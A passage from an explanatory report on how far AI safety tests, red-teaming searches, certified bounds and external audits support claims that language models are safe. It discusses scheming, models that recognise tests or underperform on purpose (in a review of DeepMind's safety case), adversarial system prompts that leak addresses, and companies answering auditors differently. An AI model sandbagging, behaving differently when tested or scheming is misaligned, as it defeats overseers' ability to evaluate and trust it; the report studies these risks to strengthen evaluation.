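| Favour half the rate by 10 to 1 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Favour half the rate by 100 to 1 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |
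| Have less than a 5% chance of occurring at the stated rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |

AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough for a run with no failures to favour a failure rate of 0.5% over 1% by 10 to 1. For a harm with a rate of one in 10,000, it is too small to support any of the conclusions in the table. Kaur would want a developer whose model produced no harmful outputs on AdvBench to report the upper bound of one in 174 instead of announcing that it observed none.

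For any harm rate below about one in 72,000, a run of 100,000 prompts with no failures favours half that rate over the full rate by less than 2 to 1. Kaur concludes that for rarer harms people should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other evidence. The budget of 100,000 prompts is an assumption, though. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations when they simulated deployments of OpenAI's models, and at that size the limit would be about one in 940,000. Comparing the full rate with zero, instead of with half the rate, also takes only about half as many prompts to reach the same ratio.

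The threshold τ should come from the decision. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model would cost L times as much as delaying a safe one. Release is then worthwhile only if the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1/L after the test. A clean result therefore has to bring the earlier odds down to 1/L, which requires

τ = 1 / (L × odds of unsafe before the test).

If L is 100 and the prior odds are even, τ is 0.01 and a 1% harm rate requires 915 clean prompts. A regulator who began with odds of 1 to 9 that the model was unsafe would need only 478. Two regulators who agree on L can therefore reasonably ask for tests of different lengths.

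Comparing two models takes more prompts than judging one. Kaur estimates that a test of AdvBench's size (520 prompts) has only a 23% chance of detecting the difference between a model with a 0.5% harm rate and one with a 1% rate. Raising the chance to 80% would take about 3,700 prompts for each model. A run of 520 prompts with no failures can therefore be good evidence that a model's harm rate is below 1%, but running two models on that many prompts usually fails to show which is safer.

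### A clean result against one observed failure

It would be natural to assume that one harmful answer always outweighs a clean result. Kaur compares the two for 520 prompts, again setting a harm rate against half that rate:

| Rates compared | A clean result favours | One harmful answer in 520 favours |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | the lower rate, 13.7 to 1 | the lower rate, 6.8 to 1 |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | the lower rate, 3.7 to 1 | the lower rate, 1.8 to 1 |
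| 0.1% and 0.05% | the lower rate, 1.3 to 1 | the higher rate, 1.5 to 1 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | the lower rate, 1.03 to 1 | the higher rate, 1.9 to 1 |

A model with a 1% harm rate would give about five harmful answers to 520 prompts, and one with half that rate would give two or three. A single harmful answer is fewer than expected at either rate, so it favours the lower one. Kaur's headline comparison is that, at a 1% harm rate, a run with no harmful answers provides 1.4 times as much evidence, measured in bits, as a run with one. This is correct, but both results favour the lower rate, so the comparison does not show that the absence of harm is stronger evidence than its presence.

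When harm rates are low, one harmful answer favours the higher rate by at most 2 to 1, because the worse model fails only twice as often as the better one. A clean result at these low rates provides almost no evidence. With 520 prompts, one harmful answer and a clean result are equally strong evidence at a harm rate of about 0.13%, and doubling the number of prompts halves that rate.

A single reproduced example of a dangerous output nearly settles whether the model can produce it at all, leaving only the chance that the finding is mistaken. A clean result is weak evidence that the model can't, because a model that rarely produces the output would usually pass. Kaur warns against comparing the weight of a failure as evidence about ability with the weight of a clean result as evidence about frequency, because this comparison makes failures look far more informative about harm rates than they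 are.

### Judging a search for failures

Besides running fixed lists of prompts, safety testers use *red teaming*, in which people or programs act as attackers and adapt to what the model does. Developers often report the success rate of these attacks. But a high success rate alone does not make a failed attack reassuring, because the attack might succeed about as often against safe models as against unsafe ones.

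Let q₁ be the probability that a search finds harm in an unsafe model and q₀ the probability that it finds harm in an acceptable one. If n independent searches find nothing, the likelihood ratio for unsafe against acceptable is

[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n.

Kaur's invented numbers show the effect:

| Finds harm in an unsafe model | Finds harm in an acceptable model | One search without a find favours "acceptable" by | Five searches |
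|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 to 1 | 59,049 to 1 |
| 90% | 85% | 1.5 to 1 | 7.6 to 1 |
| 90% | 90% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

All three searches have the same success rate against unsafe models. A single search of the first kind provides about as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts from a fixed list used to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. Kaur's pessimism about rare harms therefore applies much more to long lists of weak prompts than to skilled searches.

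The calculation can go wrong if testers count each message as an independent search. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each building on the last reply, has carried out only one search. To get a second independent search, someone has to start again without using what the expert learned in the first.

Testers also have to estimate both probabilities. They can estimate q₁ by searching a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their searches succeed against them. The search may succeed more often against the reference model than against the model under test, particularly if the latter recognises tests. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a model that everybody accepts as safe enough. If testers can only put an upper limit on q₀, they can use that limit in the formula, and the result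 will understate the search's value.

### How far safety prompts are from ordinary chat

Kaur also measured how closely two public safety benchmarks, AdvBench (520 prompts) and HarmBench (400 prompts), resemble real conversations. The real conversations were represented by 9,089 opening messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of chats with language models. One method compared the words in the prompts, and the other used a small neural network to compare their meaning. On both measures, prompts within the benchmarks had an average similarity to one another of 0.18 to 0.19, but their similarity to real messages was only about 0.06.

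This confirms that the benchmarks do not represent ordinary chat, which is expected because people wrote the prompts to provoke harm. It is weak evidence of how a model's harm rate would differ between the benchmarks and ordinary chat, since differently worded requests can be equally risky and a model can answer similar requests very differently. By other distance measures, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from ordinary chat. This is hard to reconcile with Kaur's description of them as partly redundant samples from one narrow region, and it means that a model with no failures on one benchmark may still fail on the other.

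The more important comparison is with requests from people who really intend harm. Kaur knows of no large public collection of such requests and thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks. Until someone builds one, the assumption linking a safety benchmark to real attacks rests mostly on the judgement of the people who wrote the prompts.

### Prompts that fail once in thousands of attempts

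A model can respond to the same prompt differently each time, so the number of prompts and the number of responses are different sample sizes. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. The testers collected five responses to each prompt, but the card does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. Because the published figure counts prompts, users cannot work out from it how often a response will be harmful.

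Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much a test can miss when it uses only one answer per request. They gave five small models with public weights 313 plainly harmful requests, without any trick to get around the models' safety training. For each request, they took one answer in which the model always chose its most likely next word, then drew 10,000 random answers.

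| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Few users would ask the same question 10,000 times, but a popular model may get it from that many people.

Drawing 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation. Angell and colleagues need fewer answers because they sample from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often. They then weight each answer by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the altered one, just as a user can reweight test questions to match a different mix. Suppose half of the altered model's answers are harmful, and these have an average weight of 1/5,000. The estimated harm rate of the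 real model is then 0.5 × 1/5,000, or one in 10,000. The method needed only 500 answers to estimate probabilities of about that size.

Small changes in wording greatly affected how likely a model was to answer harmfully. Another AI model rewrote 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, keeping the meaning. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million in the original wording and 19% in the worst of the 25 versions. Finding no failures with one wording, even after thousands of attempts, is therefore poor evidence about the same request in other words.

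Where Angell and colleagues could check their estimates against brute-force sampling, the two agreed well. But 10,000 answers cannot confirm a probability of one in a million, so the smallest estimates depend on the method being right. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and an AI judge decided which answers were harmful. Angell and colleagues did not test reasoning models or long conversations.

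### Forecasting failures in a larger deployment

If testers know the probability of harm for each prompt, and not just whether one answer was harmful, they can try to predict failures that no test prompt has produced. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a method for this at Anthropic:

1. Estimate, for each test query, the probability p that it produces the unwanted behaviour.
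2. Convert each probability into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that reach it.
4. Extend the line to smaller shares, such as the top one in 100,000, to predict the riskiest query in a deployment of that size.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It is an assumption about queries riskier than any in the test, so the test cannot confirm it.

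Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes and models they tried, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

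Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular text, which takes little compute but covers only one of the many ways to give a harmful answer. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and looked for a key term. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time. All the models are now old, and the simulated deployments were at most a thousand times the size of the test. Extending the line to billions of queries would go much further than anybody has checked.

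The method also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues note that attackers may adapt to a model and that users may give it new tasks. Angell and colleagues avoided this problem by testing their forecasts on a random 70% of the reworded requests, using estimates from the other 30%. The forecasts were accurate, but because the split was random, versions of the same request probably ended up in both parts. That makes the task easier than predicting failures on new requests.

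Williams and colleagues also forecast that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in 0.003% or more of real conversations with GPT-5.4. Their automated audit of those conversations found none. By the rule of three, about 100,000 independent conversations without a case would support an upper limit of 0.003% if the audit catches every case. If it catches half, the limit doubles to 0.006%. The one new behaviour the audit is known to detect, calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, was fairly common, so rarer behaviour could be harder to find.

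In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) stress that a very small probability of a behavior depends on both the model and the distribution of prompts. They generate artificial prompts from an explicit distribution, which lets them compare models on equal terms. Their estimates for the same model vary substantially between distributions. They therefore warn against reading the results as rates in deployment.

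### An external review of DeepMind's safety case

All these methods quantify what a test run with no failures shows. For some claims, nobody can do so convincingly, and reviewers have to compare the rival hypotheses in words. A recent example is Google DeepMind's claim that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro is unable to cause severe harm by *scheming*, meaning covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. Google DeepMind made this claim in a published *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

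DeepMind claims that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm by scheming. It then reports tests in which Gemini 2.5 Pro did not show enough of these abilities. Poor performance on these tests is reassuring, much like a run with no failures on a list of harmful prompts.

Barrett and colleagues (2026) assessed the argument from outside in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people worked on the review for about one day a week over three months, with little contact with DeepMind. They set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the bias of people who review their own work. They could not establish whether DeepMind had used the safety case in a real decision or meant it as research, but they judged it by the standards for a real decision.

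For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the test results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. This is the same comparison as in a likelihood ratio. Their answers depended on how much was claimed:

| Ability | Narrow claim | Support | Stronger claim | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth | The model does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate | The model lacks top human-level stealth that would matter in deployment | Weak |
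| Situational awareness | Current models do not reliably show the specific behaviours that the tests measure | Moderate | Current models lack basic situational awareness that would matter in deployment | Weak |

The same poor test result can support the narrow claim that a model cannot usually do the tested tasks more than it supports the stronger claim that the model lacks the ability altogether. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model without the ability would do badly on the tests 90% of the time, and a model that can usually do these tasks would do badly 20% of the time. A poor result then favours the narrow claim by 4.5 to 1. For the stronger claim, the alternatives also include models that have the ability but would not show it in these tests. They might need tools or memory that the tests did not provide, or they might underperform on purpose. If this wider group of models would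 do badly 60% of the time, the same result favours the stronger claim by only 1.5 to 1.

Barrett and colleagues object that DeepMind had not shown that the model was trying its best or made clear which tools and accumulated information the deployed system would have. They also think the situational awareness tests are narrow and the stealth tests are less independent of one another than their number suggests.

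The reviewers chose not to publish likelihood ratios because the probabilities would have been highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main disagreements were about what the tests measured and whether the results would carry over to deployment. This was sensible, since a precise number would have suggested knowledge they did not have. The two reviewers who used likelihood ratios to weigh the evidence found that doing so made them examine it more carefully, but that the resulting verdicts were not directly useful.

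DeepMind's argument also assumes that a model would need great stealth to cause severe harm, a premise that does not depend on test results. If it is false, even proof that a model lacked stealth would not make the model safe. The reviewers point to the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty software update crashed 8.5 million computers and cost at least an estimated $2 billion in the UK alone. Nobody had to hide anything, because the update went out through a trusted channel and ordinary checks failed to stop it. Their second example, a software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, falls short of their own threshold for severe harm, $1 billion in losses. Both were accidents, so they do not show that a model could do the same on purpose without being caught beforehand. But the CrowdStrike case is enough to require DeepMind to explain why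 its oversight would stop a single harmful change, and the reviewers found only a short comparison with human employees in support of that premise.

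## Guarantees for a stated set of prompts and for every prompt

Several of the reviewers' objections to DeepMind's safety case were about what its tests covered. Anyone who gives a formal guarantee has to settle this beforehand and state which prompts the guarantee applies to, which property of the answers they checked and, if they relied on a sample, the confidence level. Instead of "the assistant scored 88%", they might say "with 95% confidence, the assistant correctly answers at least 85% of the questions that this program generates, according to this answer key".

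A guarantee can cover a random prompt from a written specification, one particular prompt, or every possible prompt. BEAVER and Lumos, which researchers at the University of Illinois published in December 2025, deal with single prompts and written specifications. Domain certification, also from 2025, covers every prompt.

### Writing the prompts as a program

Lumos is a small programming language for describing distributions of prompts (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, *Lumos*, 2025). The tester first builds a graph whose points stand for things such as questions or parts of a scene, and whose lines connect related ones. A Lumos program then picks part of the graph at random, using weights the tester chooses, and puts it into a text template. To simulate a long conversation, the program can follow a random path through a graph of questions and ask them in that order. For models that interpret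 images, other software turns the description into a picture.

Each run of the program is an independent draw from the same distribution. Confidence intervals require this, and users of a hand-picked benchmark can only assume it. The tester runs prompts through the model, counts the answers with the desired property, and calculates a Clopper–Pearson interval, which works even for small samples because it uses exact binomial probabilities. The tester doesn't need access to the model's internals.

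*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) specifies its prompts in a similar way. Its privacy test has 50 requests, each for one person's address in the Enron corpus, a public collection of company emails. For each request, a program generated 200 adversarial system prompts (instructions a model receives before the user's message). The researchers drew 300 pairs at random from the resulting 10,000 equally likely pairs of request and system prompt.

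### Bounding the answers to one prompt

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these probabilities. BEAVER uses them directly instead of sampling answers and counting failures:

1. Start with an empty answer, which has a probability of 1.
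2. Take the most probable item that is still unresolved. If it is an unfinished answer, run the model once to get the probability of each continuation.
3. If it is a complete answer, apply the checker, a program that passes or fails it.
4. Repeat until every unresolved item has a probability at or below a chosen tolerance.

The probability of an acceptable answer is at least the total probability of the answers that passed. It is at most 1 minus the total probability of those that failed.

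Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that must write a command to list files. The checker fails any answer containing certain dangerous commands, and the tolerance is 0.08. After eight runs of the model, three answers with probabilities of 0.30, 0.18 and 0.10 have passed, and one with a probability of 0.09 has failed. The probability of an acceptable answer is therefore between 0.58 and 0.91. The gap of 0.33 is the combined probability of answers and beginnings of answers that are individually too improbable to examine.

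These bounds need no confidence level, because BEAVER calculates them from the model's own probabilities. Sampling gives weaker results for rare harms. In an example from *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026), a model produced no harmful answers to a prompt at one randomness setting, so the 99% confidence interval for the probability of harm started at zero. The same model produced four harmful answers at a higher setting.

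Nazeri and colleagues instead search for harmful answers and add up their exact probabilities, which gives a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer. They can use any rule of thumb to guide the search, since missing a harmful answer only makes the bound smaller. Their method can prove that a prompt is dangerous but never that it is safe, whereas BEAVER can prove either.

### From 300 prompts to a distribution

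BEAVER classes a prompt as safe if it can prove that at least 90% of the model's answers, weighted by probability, are acceptable. It classes a prompt as risky if it can prove that fewer than 90% are. Otherwise the prompt stays undecided. The number of risky prompts in a random sample then gives a Clopper–Pearson interval for the share of the whole distribution that BEAVER would class as risky. The 2026 revision of the paper reports these results for the privacy test:

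| Model | Risky | Safe | Undecided | 95% interval for the risky share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 | 147 | 0 | 45.2% to 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 | 151 | 4 | 42.6% to 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 | 86 | 52 | 48.2% to 59.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 | 124 | 19 | 46.5% to 58.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 | 133 | 16 | 44.5% to 56.1% |

Wadhwa and colleagues conclude with 95% confidence that, for each model, at least 42% of the distribution is risky. The lower end of an interval is also a minimum for the share that is truly risky, but the upper end is not a maximum, because undecided prompts may be risky too. For Qwen2.5-14B, the number of risky prompts in the sample could be from 162 to 214.

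The 95% confidence level applies to each model separately. Each interval's lower end has up to a 2.5% chance of being too high, so the chance that at least one of the five is too high could be as much as 12.5%. For all five models at once, the paper's 99% intervals support a minimum of 40.8% with at least 97.5% confidence.

The averages show that the leaks were concentrated in some of the prompts. Qwen3-4B's probability of giving out an address averaged at least 48.3% across all 300 prompts. The safe prompts can contribute little to that average, so the probability on the risky ones must have averaged at least 85%. If the result depends mostly on whose address the prompt asks for, the sample is weaker evidence about people outside the 50. With only about six prompts per person, the 300 prompts might be worth no more than 50 independent ones for a claim about new people. The margin would then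 grow from about 6 points to at least 14.

The checker counts any answer containing one of 3,294 Enron addresses as a leak, even if the model guessed the address from a company's usual format. The result therefore bounds how often the models output real addresses, but does not show how many they had memorised.

### One model under two specifications

Chaudhary and colleagues used Lumos to test Qwen-VL, a model that interprets images, on driving decisions. For right turns in the rain, they found with high confidence that it gives a safe response at most 10% of the time. Suppose that a carmaker writes a second specification for driving in general, in which 2% of scenes are right turns in the rain, and that nobody has tested the other scenes. The most that the Lumos result proves about the wider distribution is that the rate of safe responses is no higher than

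0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 100% = 98.2%.

Both bounds are correct for the same model, but a reader who saw only the second would have no reason to suspect that the model nearly always fails in one situation.

Readers also need the specifications to interpret published figures for email privacy. Chaudhary and colleagues, who use BEAVER to check each prompt, report that a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under adversarial prompts. The revised BEAVER paper reports that at least 45% of its own distribution of privacy prompts is risky for a Qwen3 model of that size, where a prompt is risky if the chance of a leak exceeds 10%. Both figures are minimums, so they are compatible. The difference between them does not show how much the choice of prompts matters, because the first measures the chance of a leak and the second measures the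 share of prompts that are risky.

BEAVER's toxicity tests come closer to showing that. In runs with one fixed system prompt, BEAVER classed none of 318 prompts as risky for Qwen3-4B. In later runs, where the system prompt varied at random, it classed 54 of 300 as risky. The requests and the computing budget also changed, and Wadhwa and colleagues warn against comparing the counts directly. Still, someone who saw only the earlier result could easily have concluded that the model was safe from this kind of attack.

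### A bound that holds for every prompt

An attacker does not have to draw prompts at random from anybody's specification. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, therefore limit how likely a system is to give a forbidden answer whatever the prompt. Their method suits systems with a narrow purpose, such as a health chatbot that should not give tax advice. It adds a small *guide model*, which has learned only from text about the permitted subject:

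1. The main model drafts an answer to the user's prompt.
2. The guide model calculates the probability of the same answer without seeing the prompt.
3. The system releases the answer only if the main model's probability for it is no more than c times the guide's for each token, or c^N times for an answer of N tokens.
4. Otherwise the main model tries again. After T failed attempts, the system declines to answer.

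For any prompt at all, this gives

probability of releasing an answer ≤ T × c^N × guide's probability of that answer.

The system releases an answer only if the main model's probability for it is at most c^N times the guide's, and it makes at most T attempts. The probability of releasing a given answer is therefore at most T × c^N times the guide's probability for it. T, c^N and the guide's probability don't depend on the prompt, so the bound requires no assumption about the prompt distribution.

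In an example with two ten-token answers, using probabilities from an illustration in the paper, the main model gives every token a probability of 0.1. The guide gives each token 0.05 in the answer about the permitted subject and 0.01 in the off-topic answer. If c is 4 and T is 1, the system releases the permitted answer, because the ratio of the main model's probability to the guide's is 2 per token, and rejects the off-topic answer, where the ratio is 10. The bound for the off-topic answer is (4 × 0.01)^10, or about 1 in 100 trillion. If an attacker found a prompt that made the main model certain to give this answer, the ratio would rise to 100 per token, and the system would still reject it.

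### What replaces the prompt distribution

The guarantee depends on the guide model giving forbidden answers very low probabilities. Nobody can list every forbidden answer, so Emde and colleagues use a finite sample instead. For a medical system, they used answers to general knowledge questions on other subjects, and took the highest bound for any answer in the sample as the bound for all forbidden answers. An unusual forbidden answer outside the sample might have a higher bound. The guarantee therefore relies on an assumption about which answers people might get instead of which prompts they will type.

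The bound also applies to each answer separately. Emde and colleagues suggest a limit of about one in a billion for a system that handles ten requests a second and whose owner can accept one forbidden answer a year. Such a system handles about 315 million requests a year, so at that limit one particular answer would appear about once every three years. But a forbidden idea usually has far more than 1,000 wordings, and if just 1,000 were each at the limit, one or another of them could appear about 315 times a year.

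The guide does not take the prompt as input, so it also cannot check whether an answer fits the question. "Once a year" is a reasonable answer to how often a tax report is due but a bad one to how often a person should shower. Emde and colleagues also doubt that such a small model could distinguish good advice from bad on the permitted subject. The method can therefore keep a health chatbot from discussing tax, but it offers little protection against dangerous medical advice.

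### Cost and precision

| Guarantee | What the tester needs | Reported cost | Reported precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specified prompts, sampled answers (Lumos) | A program for the prompts and access to the answers | At least one answer and one check per prompt | Depends on the number of prompts |
| One prompt (BEAVER) | The model's next-token probabilities | 3.5 seconds to about two minutes per prompt, for answers of up to 32 tokens | 0% to 17% of prompts undecided on privacy, 40% to 54% on insecure code |
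| Every prompt (domain certification) | A guide model and control of what the system releases | Medical benchmark score falls from 73.4% to 66.7% | At most 1 in 100,000 for each sampled forbidden answer |

The computation BEAVER needs rises quickly with the length of the answer. Even for short answers, it needed five to seven times as many runs of the model for each tenfold reduction in the tolerance. Outsiders also can't use it to check a model behind an API that doesn't provide the necessary probabilities, although the developer can.

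The loss of usefulness from domain certification is a bigger drawback than the extra computing. A stricter limit of one in 10 billion cut the medical score to 47.7%, because the system rejected many correct answers. The safety bound holds for every prompt, but the share of correct answers rejected depends on what users ask, so a buyer would have to measure it on their own questions. The bound also applies only to the combined system, so somebody who uses the main model without the guide gets no protection from it.

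### Changes that void a guarantee

A new system prompt can void a guarantee that covers only specified prompts, because it changes the model's input. Domain certification's bound covers every input, so it still holds under a new system prompt. Replacing the guide model or loosening the rule for releasing answers does affect the bound.

Sampling settings matter too. BEAVER's main results are for a model that chooses each token according to its unaltered probabilities. Wadhwa and colleagues repeated the insecure code test on Qwen3-4B with settings that favour likelier tokens:

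| Setting | Risky | Safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered probabilities | 103 | 53 | 144 |
| Likelier tokens favoured (temperature 0.7, top-p 0.8, top-k 20) | 102 | 189 | 9 |
| Always the most likely token | 85 | 215 | 0 |

A developer who always uses the middle setting should certify that setting, which would give a much clearer answer. If the developer publishes the weights, users can choose the setting, so a certificate for any one of these rows may not apply to what they run. Verdicts also differed between repeated runs at the same setting, on three to six of the 300 prompts, because the serving software did not calculate exactly the same probabilities each time.

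Changing the checker changes the property being checked, so two different counts can each be correct for their own definition of toxic. In earlier toxicity tests on Llama-3.1-8B, raising a classifier's threshold for calling a text toxic from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number of risky prompts from 243 to 201 out of 318.

### Guarantees for the judge

When the checker is a language model, its own error rate needs evidence. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, prove upper bounds on how often such a judge misclassifies answers as safe or unsafe. They adapt an existing judge to a set of labelled examples and calculate the bound from the same examples. Reusing the examples would normally make the judge look too accurate, so they add a penalty that grows with the number of bits needed to store the adaptation. An adaptation that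 takes fewer bits to store can memorise less about the examples.

Their most compact method can store an adaptation in 80 bits. By their formula, this adds at most about 1 percentage point to the error rate measured on 300,567 examples, and at most about 21 points to the rate measured on 792. On the larger set, the method gave upper bounds of 16.9% to 22.6% on the error rates of five judges. Ordinary fine-tuning made slightly fewer errors in testing, but its adaptations took at least 800,000 bits, and its bound was 100%, which guarantees nothing.

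Lamb and colleagues are unusually explicit that the bound holds only while the judged model's weights, sampling procedure, system prompt and distribution of prompts all stay the same. A change to any of these requires recomputing the bound with labelled examples from the new distribution. The prompts may include attacks, but the mix of prompts in use must match the mix in the labelled examples.

Even within that scope, a bound on a judge's average error may be weak evidence that it detects rare harms. If 1% of answers are harmful, a judge that labels every answer safe is wrong only 1% of the time. Anyone relying on the judge for BEAVER's verdicts would need separate error rates for harmful and harmless answers of the kinds BEAVER examines.

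### Can anyone write down the distribution that matters?

For some claims, the distribution does not have to be exactly right. To show that a model is dangerous, a tester only needs prompts that an attacker could plausibly use. If at least 42% of the prompts in BEAVER's privacy distribution are risky, an attacker who tries five at random has at least a 93% chance of hitting a risky one. Real attackers would not pick all 10,000 prompts equally often, but that hardly matters for this claim.

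A claim that a model is safe needs much more than a low average risk, because attackers choose their prompts and share the ones that work. If one of 10,000 prompts reliably produces harm, a random draw has a 0.01% chance of finding it, but an attacker who knows the prompt can use it repeatedly. Even the collection of real attackers' requests that Kaur calls for would become outdated as attackers adapted.

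Ordinary use is easier to describe because a firm can sample its past queries, though this leaves out untested uses. The firm knows the distribution most exactly when software writes the prompts, for instance by inserting customer records into a fixed template. A certificate for that template and a random sample of those records would closely match the real task until somebody edited the template.

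When attackers can choose the prompt, it may be easier to list the forbidden answers than the possible prompts. Harmful advice takes too many forms to list, but 3,294 email addresses can be listed. Suppose a system can reply only with a bare address, and domain certification limits the probability of each listed address to one in 10 billion for any prompt. The chance that the system gives out any of them is then at most about one in 3 million per request. If it can put an address inside a longer message, there are again too many forbidden answers to list.

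Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that developers publish a certified risk for each checker and prompt distribution, so that anyone adopting the model can repeat the calculation with the prompts they expect. This would help a buyer whose use differs from the developer's specification. But the developer could also train for the published target, so a buyer has good reason to run the calculation on prompts the developer has not seen.

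## Auditing a company that can prepare for the audit

A buyer who tests a model on private prompts must assume that those prompts get the same treatment as everyone else's. This is reasonable if the buyer runs the model on their own computers. But if a company runs the model and an outsider sends it queries, the company decides what the outsider sees. In an audit, the company has an interest in the result and may know which inputs the auditor will use. Developers want good benchmark scores too, but they usually get them by changing the model, and the changed model then goes to every user. An audited company that recognises the test can leave its model as it is and change only the answers it gives the auditor, even if the model doesn't recognise the test.

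### A lender with two sets of answers

Suppose a lender approves 50% of men and 35% of women in ordinary use. An auditor sends it the records of 1,000 men and 1,000 women in a single batch. The lender recognises the records as the auditor's and approves 45% of each group. The auditor reports a gap of zero, with a 95% margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points, although the gap in ordinary use is 15 points. Sending ten times as many records would shrink the margin to 1.4 points, but the estimate would still be zero.

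The audit correctly describes how the lender treats records it recognises. The result applies to ordinary use only under the linking assumption that the lender treats other applicants the same way, which is false here. A lender that always approves 45% of each group would have produced the same result. The likelihood ratio between the two lenders is therefore 1, so the audit certifies nothing about ordinary use.

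If the lender recognises only a share r of the records, the audit should show a gap of 15 × (1 − r) points. At 80% recognition the gap is 3 points, which is within the margin of error for 2,000 records, so adding a few unmarked records to a recognisable batch is not enough to detect it.

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) points out that auditors usually have to notify a platform before an audit. It also cites two cases involving Meta. In one, researchers found inconsistencies in data the company had given them. In the other, a study of Facebook's recommendation algorithm drew criticism because the algorithm had behaved differently before and during the study. Neither discrepancy proves that Meta meant to mislead anyone, but an auditor's evidence would have been unreliable either way.

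### Checking for fairness and honesty

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues study yes-or-no decisions. The company uses a model h_p for its users but may give the auditor answers from a different model, h_m. The auditor measures *demographic parity*, the difference between two groups' approval rates:

gap = P(approve | group 1) − P(approve | group 0).

F is the set of all models with a gap of zero. The auditor also has a set H_a of models that she could reasonably expect to see, given what she knows about the task. She then checks two things:

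- Is h_m in F? If so, the company looks fair.
- Is h_m in H_a? If so, the company looks honest.

The setting assumes that the company's real model is in H_a, so an honest company never fails the honesty check. It also assumes that H_a and F overlap, because otherwise the auditor would know that the company was unfair without an audit. The company receives all the queries at once and recognises every one, which is deliberately the worst case for the auditor.

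The auditor therefore gets no protection from expectations based on a public dataset, a published model or anything else the company can find. If the company knows H_a, it can choose a model from the overlap between H_a and F and pass both checks. For example, if the auditor takes her loan records from a public file, the lender can look up who repaid and choose answers that are both plausible and equal for men and women.

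Earlier research tried to use knowledge of the model's type instead. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) studies a company that declares the type, answers the audit honestly, and may then switch to any model of that type that gives the same answers on the audited records. The paper proves that if the type is flexible enough to fit any set of answers, no method of choosing records does better than picking them at random. In its experiments, more flexible models, which companies commonly use, were also harder to audit robustly.

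### How private answers expose altered ones

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues therefore have the auditor collect records whose outcomes she knows. She shows the company the records but not the outcomes, and expects an honest model's error rate on them to stay below a threshold τ. To hide its gap, the company has to change some decisions, and it adds an error whenever it changes a correct one.

Say the auditor sends records for 100 men and 100 women and knows the right decision for each. The lender's ordinary model approves 50 of the men and 35 of the women, and 20 of its 200 decisions are wrong. To report 45 approvals in each group, the lender has to reject five more men and approve ten more women. What this does to its errors depends on which 15 decisions it changes:

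| Decisions the lender changes | Errors afterwards | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 right ones | 35 | 17.5% |
| About as many right as wrong | About 20 | About 10% |
| 15 wrong ones | 5 | 2.5% |

With a threshold of 15%, the auditor catches the lender only in the first row. A sensible lender that does not know the outcomes would change the decisions where its model's confidence was lowest. Those decisions are often little better than guesses, so changing them adds few errors.

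The auditor's private answers are part of her background knowledge, k. If she shares them before the audit, she can no longer check for honesty.

### When detection is possible

The chance of catching the company depends on the threshold distance τ and on the distance δ from the true answers to the nearest set of answers with no gap.

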